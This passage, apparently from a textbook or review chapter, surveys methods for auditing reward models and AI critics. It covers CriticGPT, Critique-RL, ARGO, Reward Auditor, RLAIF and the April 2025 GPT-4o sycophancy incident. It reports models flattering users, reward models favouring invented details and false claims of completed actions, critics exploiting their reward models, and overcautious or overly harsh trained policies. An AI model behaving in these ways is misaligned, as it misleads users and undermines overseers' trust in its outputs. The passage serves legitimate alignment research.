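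Some of the extra flaws could have been false, since labelers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help from model critiques and 27% of the time without it. The summary writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without. Labelers wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones still increased. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

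A model may also detect that an answer is bad without being able to describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's estimate of the probability that a summary had a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged how serious the problem was. Selecting by probability estimate produced better summaries, and this advantage didn't shrink in larger models. An audit that acts only on written objections can therefore miss errors that the same model would have caught with a score.

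But the score may not always reflect knowledge of a flaw. For example, the model might recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries are often weak. The result also depends on the task, as the critiques did better than the scores on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic for code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It reads a question and an answer, then quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

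Training such a critic requires people to judge critiques, and they often disagree. They may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that every critique has missed the real problem. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors tested their bugs on an existing critic and aimed for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked three model critiques alongside their own description. Because they knew the bug, they could easily see which critiques had caught it.

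The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF on these rankings. The critic therefore depends on its own reward model and could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as any policy could. Critics trained without the planted bugs did far worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because noisier rankings produced a worse reward model.

Planted bugs also influence which errors the critic reports. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search procedure described below, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, although its objections were more often correct.

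### Catching more bugs means inventing more

A critique with ten objections is more likely to include the real bug than a critique with two, but it is also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search procedure. They force the critic to begin a comment by quoting some of the code, sample four continuations and keep the two that the critic's reward model scores highest. They extend both in the same way for three more rounds, which gives 28 candidate critiques in total. The final choice is the critique $c$ with the highest value of

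$$S(c) = r(c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $h(c)$ is the number of quoted passages with comments, and $\lambda$ sets how much each extra comment is worth. Suppose one critique scores 1.8 with three comments and another scores 1.2 with five. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the first wins by 2.4 to 2.2, and at $\lambda = 0.4$ the second wins by 3.2 to 3.0. A developer can thus make the critic more or less aggressive without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting gives the best training data, because finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

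In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a function was supposed to open only files inside a certain folder, and it checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT correctly objected that another folder whose name began the same way would pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues say it overstated how serious the other issues were. In another example, about encryption, they say at least one of its comments describes a bug that doesn't exist.

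CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than ChatGPT, but far more of both than human reviewers. Contractors judged which reported bugs were real, and they could be wrong too.

### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years of Python experience, took about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code. On the planted bugs, other contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the relevant Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

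The margin was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The overall rating also covers accuracy, brevity and style, so neither figure is a detection rate. The test is also easier than it sounds because it includes only bugs that a person had already caught while rating ChatGPT's answers. It therefore can't measure how well the critic finds natural bugs that people miss.

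In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Other contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time. Critiques from these human-CriticGPT teams were no more thorough than those from CriticGPT alone, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so people helped mostly by removing bad objections.

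OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes this result as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. The figure measures how often critiques written with help were preferred to those written without it, and it doesn't show that people with help would give more accurate preference labels.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

The experiment closest to an audit of the training signal used ChatGPT's own training data. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large set of answers that a contractor had already rated flawless. When the critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. CriticGPT flagged hundreds of errors this way, even though it had been specially trained on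 code and most of the tasks did not involve code.

When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. This fourfold difference may have arisen because the critic picked out worse answers, because its critiques helped reviewers see problems they would otherwise have missed, or because reviewers believed some false objections. Separating these effects would require people to rate the flagged answers again without the critiques.

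The 24% figure also means that reviewers didn't confirm a serious problem in about three quarters of the flagged answers, though some of those answers may have had smaller flaws. Overturning verdicts automatically makes sense only if more than half of the flags are right, and 24% is well short of that if only serious problems count. The critic was useful here because it helped people decide where to look. Its own reward model could improve the selection further. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly, they found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

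This audit examined human ratings, not a reward model's scores, but a reward model trained on an undeserved "flawless" rating can learn to reward the same fault elsewhere.

### When critiques don't help

McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether catching more bugs leads to better labels, and found little sign that it does. For difficult competition problems, they paired a program that passed its tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. This experiment is a better test of preference labeling than the 63% result, because the test suite determines which program is correct.

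McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. They sampled many programs to find a correct one for each problem, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. Newer models may do better when they can reason at length. DeepSeek-R1's high score on RM-Bench's math pairs is some evidence for this, although pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how many false objections a model would write.

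Another of their tests suggests that critics can catch some errors that a classifier makes with confidence. They trained language models to predict whether a piece of code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these classifiers was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A router that sends only low-confidence cases to a critic would have skipped these. But the 54% is only a detection rate, and a critic that lists several problems has several chances to name the right one. Without the critic's false-alarm rate on clean code, we can't tell whether its verdicts would be more accurate than the classifier's overall.

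OpenAI also notes that it trained CriticGPT on fairly short answers and studied only errors that a critic can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues add that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If those biases are consistent, they could make the trained policy worse. OpenAI didn't test this, because it never trained a policy on the assisted labels in these experiments.

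### Critiques inside the reward model

A reward model can also take critiques as input. It first produces or receives a critique $z$, then computes $r(x,[y;z])$, the score of the answer with the critique appended, instead of $r(x,y)$.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe Critic-RM in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer in a preference dataset, each with a score from 1 to 10. A pair stays in the training data only if the answer that people chose has the higher average score. The model then either merges the ten critiques into new ones or ranks them and keeps the best two. Training begins with writing critiques and shifts to predicting rewards in the last pass through the data, because reward models tend to overfit when they see the same pairs repeatedly.

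The paper reports gains of 3.7% to 7.3%, a range that combines comparisons with two baselines. On RewardBench, a standard reward model trained on the same preference data scored 86.4%, and two versions of Critic-RM scored 89.6% and 90.5%. That is a relative gain of 3.7% to 4.7%, or 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The larger gains are over Llama 3.1 405B, a much bigger model prompted as a judge, which scored 84.1%.

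More than half of the improvement over the standard reward model came from the safety section, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Accuracy on the reasoning section rose by at most 2.6 points. Xu and colleagues' stronger judge hardly helped on safety, but their reward model was already accurate there.

Some of the gain may come from cleaner data. The filter removes pairs on which the model disagrees with the human label, and Yu and colleagues found that removing noisy pairs improved the standard reward model too. Without filtering, Critic-RM did poorly. Critiques also can't correct the labels, because the model learns only from pairs on which its scores agree with the labels. If labelers preferred an answer for its length, the critiques that pass the filter are likely to give some other reason for preferring it.

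An example in the paper shows that a better verdict can come with a false objection. The prompt asked for a time when the writer had to make a difficult decision, and people preferred a story about a construction project to one about fixing a software bug. The standard reward model scored the software story higher, by 0.56 to 0.27, while Critic-RM scored the construction story higher, by 0.97 to 0.07. Critic-RM's critique reasonably objected that the software answer described solving a problem instead of making a decision. But it also said that the answer contained no personal anecdote, though both answers were first-person stories, and the scores alone would not reveal this mistake.

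Poor critiques can make a reward model less accurate. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 5,000 human-labeled pairs, adding critiques from one of six language models. The table gives the reward models' accuracy in percent on three sections of RewardBench. It omits the ordinary chat section, where most of them did worse than guessing after so little training.

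| Reward model built on | Source of critiques | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | None | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command R 35B | None | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R 35B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 71.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 |
| Command R 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

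With the weak base model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised reasoning accuracy by 20 points, while critiques from the small Llama chat model lowered it by 11. Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, and even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques slightly lowered its reasoning and safety scores while improving its hard chat score. Critiques from Command R+, a larger model from the same developer, cut Command R's reasoning accuracy from 90.3% to 72.8%. A critic that improves a weak reward model can therefore harm a stronger one, as the break-even condition predicts for an auditor that overrides verdicts.

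Good critiques helped most when human labels were scarce. With a 35-billion-parameter base model, 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques produced a more accurate reward model than 200,000 pairs without critiques. The advantage of Command R+ critiques had largely disappeared by 200,000 pairs. Ye and colleagues measured only benchmark accuracy and didn't train policies with these reward models.

### Why a helpful critic can be a poor judge

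One way to train a critic without human rankings is to reward it when its feedback leads to a better answer. A model called the actor answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises its answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, show why this can fail to teach the critic which answers are wrong. They trained small open models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers, and first tried three rewards based on the revision:

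| What the reward measures | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer kept | Right answer broken | Wrong answer still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction, with a small bonus for keeping right answers | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With any of these rewards, the critic can be wrong about the original answer and still earn full credit. If it calls a right answer wrong and the actor keeps the answer anyway, the critic earns the same reward as if it had approved the answer. If it approves a wrong answer and the actor happens to fix it, the critic still gets credit for the correction.

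The first reward also encourages caution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter actor answered 66% correctly. A critic that approved everything would earn about 66% of the maximum reward without finding any errors, as long as the actor left approved answers alone. The second reward gives the same incentive, because it only subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't change. The third reward encourages objections. The critic gains 1 for fixing a wrong answer and loses 0.2 for breaking a right one, so objecting increases its total reward as long as it breaks fewer than five right answers for every wrong one it fixes.

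The critics behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. With the first two rewards they became too cautious, so the actor broke fewer right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. With the third they became too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but was also more likely to break right ones. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of either right or wrong answers but worsened its judgment of the other kind.

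Critique-RL adds a direct reward for the critic's verdict on whether the original answer is right. In the first stage, the critic receives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, it receives 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict was correct, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Critique-RL raised the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy to 82.8%. Four other training methods, including two that reward only the revision, gave between 65.1% and 69.3%. Those scores are only 2 to 6 points above the 63.1% that a critic would get by calling every answer wrong, since the actor was right 36.9% of the time. After revision, the actor's accuracy was 48.6% with Critique-RL and at most 46.1% with the other methods.

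A critic with poor judgment can make the actor less accurate than it would be with no critic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the 7-billion-parameter actor scored 63.4% alone and 59.5% with a critic trained only to imitate example critiques. With the Critique-RL critic, it scored 65.8%.

The direct reward needs an answer key during training, and even a critic trained with one misjudged some answers. When a perfect verifier identified the wrong MATH answers and the critic only had to explain how to fix them, the smaller actor's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 53.3%.

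## Can an audit reveal what a reward model has learned to favour?

Checking verdicts one at a time shows how often a reward model is wrong, but not necessarily why. A developer who finds 50 wrong verdicts will want to know whether they have a common cause, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model consistently favours. Even strong reward models have such biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five and found continuing problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also found a new bias, towards the styles of particular language models.

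Testing for a known bias is fairly easy. To find unknown biases, an auditor has to work out what the reward model favours and describe it in words.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). It searches for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, that leads a language model judge to the same preferences as the reward model. ARGO repeats four steps:

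1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. This model is the policy in ARGO's own training loop, not the policy that the reward model normally trains.
2. A fixed reasoning model judges pairs of answers with each rubric. A rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the rubric writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
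4. ARGO rewrites the rubric writer's prompt, adding feedback on what worked in the last round and what didn't.

The goal is to find the rubric that brings the judge's probabilities as close as possible to the reward model's, averaged over many pairs:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

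If the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being better and the judge gives it 60%, the KL divergence is 0.23. If the judge gives it 30%, the divergence is 0.79. But if the reward model gives it 55% and the judge 45%, the divergence is 0.02, even though they favour different answers. The search therefore concentrates on pairs where the reward model has a strong preference.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A top rubric for Population A ranked concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and steps, above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed apparent biases toward answers that confidently confirmed the user's premise and against answers that refused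 to guess.

The rubric for Population B gave more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly. It penalized invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences don't explain all of the contrast.

In a separate test, a reward model learned from people's choices between web pages that had the same content but looked different. ARGO's rubric ranked content quality, layout and typography above usability. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken. This may not be a mistake, since the raters were comparing the pages' looks. It becomes a problem if a developer uses that score as the only reward for building web pages, and Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for whether the page works.

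### Predicting a verdict without explaining it

On held-out pairs from Population A, the rubrics were about 76% accurate when ARGO trained them on the reward model's labels, and about 64% accurate when it trained them on the original human labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, but they don't specify whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with people. If it measures agreement with the reward model, the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of label. If it measures agreement with people, noise in the human labels would lower the figure even for a very good rubric.

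At 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model still favor different answers in about one pair in four, and the rubric can't explain those verdicts. The rubric may also leave out rare preferences. Including a bias that decides 2% of verdicts can raise agreement by at most two points, so finding it improves ARGO's results little, even though training could make the bias much more common.

The rubric may also predict a verdict correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, and the longer answer also has more concrete examples in 80% of pairs. A rubric that rewards concrete examples would match 80% of the verdicts and be wrong about the reason for all of them. Some of the agreement also comes from the judge, since a capable model would often agree with a decent reward model without any rubric. In ARGO's training on Population B, the later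 rubrics dropped most of their explicit scoring rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement improved, but the rubrics explained less of how the judge reached its decisions.

Finding the cause requires changing one feature of an answer and scoring it again. Sodhi and colleagues don't report such a test of their rubrics. For the web page, they could repair the buttons and see whether the score rises. For Population A, they could take an answer that accepts a false premise, edit it to correct the premise, and compare the scores.

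*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on fairly small open models, measures prediction and explanation separately. Its explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and names three behaviors that could account for the difference in scores, such as solving a problem step by step. To test prediction, a judge reads one of these behaviors and picks the answer that fits it better. The prediction is correct if the reward model also scored that answer higher. To test the explanation, a language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

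The results below are for one reward model, FsfairX, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer.

| Source of the explanations | Predict the preferred answer | Pass both edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, before learning from edits | 73.6% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer, after learning from edits | 91.6% | 48.4% |

Even the trained explainer's explanations pass the edit test only 48.4% of the time, although they predict the verdict more than nine times out of ten. That pass rate is still well above chance, since about 25% would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random. Some of the failures may come from the editing model, which can change more than it should.

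The test is also lenient because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. In one example, a user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The better answer scored 6.7 points higher, and one explanation was that it clarified the context. Adding a clarification to the worse answer raised its score by 5.6 points. Removing the clarification from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points, but the explanation still passed.

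He and colleagues also used the explanations to retrain reward models. For RM-Mistral-7B they identified six superficial habits, including padding and overly formal language. They added these habits to the worse answers in a set of pairs and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of such weaknesses, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations helped more on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where they raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5 and ordinary data raised it to only 70.1.

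### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Edits can also guide the search from the beginning. In the method of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models then write two versions of each answer, one with the feature and one without. For a feature $A$, the reward model's bias is the average difference in score:

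$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x,y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgment, compares the same versions. $J(A)$ is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. Wang and colleagues call the feature a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favours the feature but the judge more often prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and tests again.

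The audit covered an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that was then in first place on RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. The strangest finding was that the reward model preferred three spaces between words when users asked for opinions on politics. The search first tried spelling mistakes and then repeated words, which both lowered the score, and then extra spacing, which raised it. A person listing possible biases would be unlikely to think of this one.

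The search also suggested that unsourced quotations from officials raised the reward model's score for answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then ran a broader test and found that invented details in general raised the score by 2.5 points on average, while the judge preferred them only about 16% of the time. The search had found one case of a wider problem, so people still need to read the examples behind each description.

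The search can easily miss biases because its first proposals come from features in the sampled answers. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the search found them most reliably if the feature appeared in some answers but not others. The search also misses any bias that the judge shares. If Claude favoured flattery as much as the reward model did, $J(A)$ would exceed 0.5 and flattery wouldn't count as a bias. Some biases it finds, such as the one for triple spacing, may never matter in training because policies rarely write that way.

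All of these methods work from scores, though some detectors read a reward model's internal activations instead.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, start from a list of changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and test whether each one makes a reward model less confident in the right answer. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the answer the benchmark labels as better. If it is $M_i$ for pair $i$ before a change and $M'_i$ afterwards, the loss is $\Delta_i = M_i - M'_i$. Over $N$ pairs, the effect size $\hat{e}$ and the test statistic $\hat{t}$ are

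$$\hat{e} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}, \qquad \hat{t} = \hat{e}\sqrt{N}$$

Suppose confidence falls by 0.03 on average over 100 pairs, and the losses have a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $\hat{e}$ is 0.3 and $\hat{t}$ is 3. The test checks whether chance could explain this by randomly flipping the signs of the losses and recalculating $\hat{t}$ many times. If the change had no systematic effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, so the flipped data show what chance alone would produce. If 4 of 999 random flips give a $\hat{t}$ of at least 3, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$. Zang and colleagues also correct for running many tests at once. They reject a reward model only if the loss is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the developer chooses.

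They test five changes to the prompt, such as adding typos, a random username or an irrelevant web link. They also test five changes to the answers, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding Markdown structure or translating the text.

On the chat pairs of RM-Bench, 22 of 26 reward models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change. All 22 lost it under translation, and 20 lost it under synonyms. According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both prompt changes and answer changes, but its results table shows significant losses of both kinds for only 15. Reward models held up much better on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

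A loss of confidence is sometimes justified. A reward model trained on little text in some language should probably have lower confidence in its judgments there, and replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning. The effect size can also be large when confidence falls slightly but consistently, such as from 95% to 94%, even though no judgments change. Stable confidence doesn't mean that a reward model is good either, since one that gave every answer the same score would show no loss.

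Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts training outcomes. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two policies, one on ordinary chat data and the other on data with the same kinds of changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The policy trained on changed data won less often when the reward model's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

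This is fairly good evidence that the audit predicts how well training tolerates such changes, although choosing ten models from both ends of the range can make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26. It doesn't show which reward model trains the best policy, because each comparison was between two policies trained with the same reward model.

ARGO can suggest preferences that nobody expected, but it doesn't test whether they cause the verdicts. Reward Auditor measures the effects of deliberate changes, but only those on its list. A developer could combine the two approaches by using ARGO to suggest a preference and then testing it with edited answers.

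### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

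The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or reports an experiment that isolates the cause.

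Some made-up numbers show how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 point higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.28$. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. An audit of the primary signal alone would find nothing wrong in either case, so the audit has to cover the combined reward.

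Before release, the update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI decided the positive results from users outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

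The user trial was a weak check on this change because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial even if its answers had become worse.

An audit with edited answers could have tested for the problem directly. For example, a user might describe a reckless business plan, and the auditor could write one answer that praises it and a similar one that points out the risks. Scoring many such pairs with the old and new combined rewards would show whether the update had shifted the preference towards praise. An auditor might have got the idea for this test from ARGO's Population A rubric, which describes a preference for accepting the user's premise. Sodhi and colleagues compare the rubric to the GPT-4o episode, but they published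 ARGO almost a year after it and don't report applying ARGO to the signals behind the update. Reward Auditor's standard tests would probably have missed the problem, because none of the ten changes affects how much an answer agrees with the user.

Even a good audit of single answers might have missed some of the sycophancy, because OpenAI found that memory made it worse in some cases. To detect this, an audit would need to include remembered details about the user.

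A clear audit result would have given the testers' doubts more weight, but it would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI had acted on it despite good results elsewhere. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look positive.

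## How reliable are AI judgments as preference labels?

Developers can train a reward model on preference labels from a language model instead of from people. To test this, they can measure how often the AI and a person pick the same answer, or train policies on each kind of label and compare the results. These tests can lead to different conclusions, partly because human labels contain many mistakes too. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback started with preference labels like these and later spread to evaluation and to rewards based on written rubrics.

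### Labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant using 16 principles they wrote instead of human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticized each answer against a principle and rewrote it. They trained a second model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

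In the second stage, which produces the preference labels, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model sees the conversation, both answers (marked A and B) and one of the principles, chosen at random. Under one principle, the better answer is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The label is a probability, which Bai and colleagues get by reading off how likely the feedback model is to answer "A" or "B" and rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1. If the model gives A 0.42 and B 0.28, the label is 0.6 in favor of A. With a soft label $t$ and a score difference $\Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$, the reward model's training loss becomes

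$$-t \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = t$, so a label of 0.6 trains the reward model toward a score difference of about 0.41, and a label of 0.99 toward a difference of about 4.6.

Soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually committed to one answer, so its probabilities were near 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. That limit discards most of the information about confidence, since a blatant violation and a close call can get the same label.

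The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than one trained with human labels for both.

However, the two policies were trained on labels made under different instructions. The people who labeled the older harmlessness data simply chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies. The crowdworkers who tested the finished policies were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one, which put the policy trained on human labels at a disadvantage. The experiment is good evidence that a short list of principles can change what the labels reward, but weak evidence that an AI labels more accurately than people following the same instructions.

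Training on the AI labels also had side effects. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They took existing human preference datasets and had PaLM 2 Large, then a leading Google model, label the same pairs again. Because the order of the answers affected its choice, they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller policy. People judged the policies:

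| Test | Starting model | Trained with human labels | Trained with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Reply rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the policy trained with AI labels over the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, with no significant difference between the policies. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

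AI labels don't need to agree closely with human labels to produce a good policy, and close agreement isn't always desirable. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, so two sets of labels can differ on many pairs and still produce similar reward models. On harmlessness, the AI labels produced a better policy than the human labels, which they could hardly have done by copying the human labels exactly.

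Agreement rates also depend on the choice of pairs. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on summaries using only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. An AI labeler will probably agree with people less often on ordinary pairs, where the better summary is less obvious.

### Better feedback or a stronger teacher?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) made the main early criticism of AI feedback. It examines a setup in which a base model first learns to imitate GPT-3.5's answers from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and then trains on feedback from GPT-4 or Claude. Because the second step also introduces a stronger teacher, any improvement may come from that change rather than from the use of feedback.

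To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained base models to imitate GPT-4's or Claude's answers, with no feedback stage. Every base model they tried did at least as well this way as with AI feedback. With Claude as the teacher, AI feedback gave no significant improvement over imitation. The apparent benefit of feedback came from comparing it with imitation of weaker answers.

The same criticism could apply to the gains over the starting model in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Their starting model for summaries had learned from Reddit users' summaries, and people preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels to those users' summaries 79% of the time. Imitating better summaries might have achieved some of the improvement. The criticism applies less to the comparison between human and AI labels, because both policies started from the same model and used the same pairs.

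Lee and colleagues also tried weaker teachers. When the AI labeler for summaries was the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeler. For helpful dialogue, they used the starting model itself as the judge, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, a gain that a stronger teacher can't explain. In that experiment, though, the judge scored answers during training instead of labeling pairs beforehand, which creates its own risks (see "What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an AI judge?").

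### Dividing the pairs between people and models

Constitutional AI uses human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. AURA sends people the pairs where the AI's verdict looks least certain. Lee and colleagues found that simply combining human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone, though they think other ways of combining them might work.

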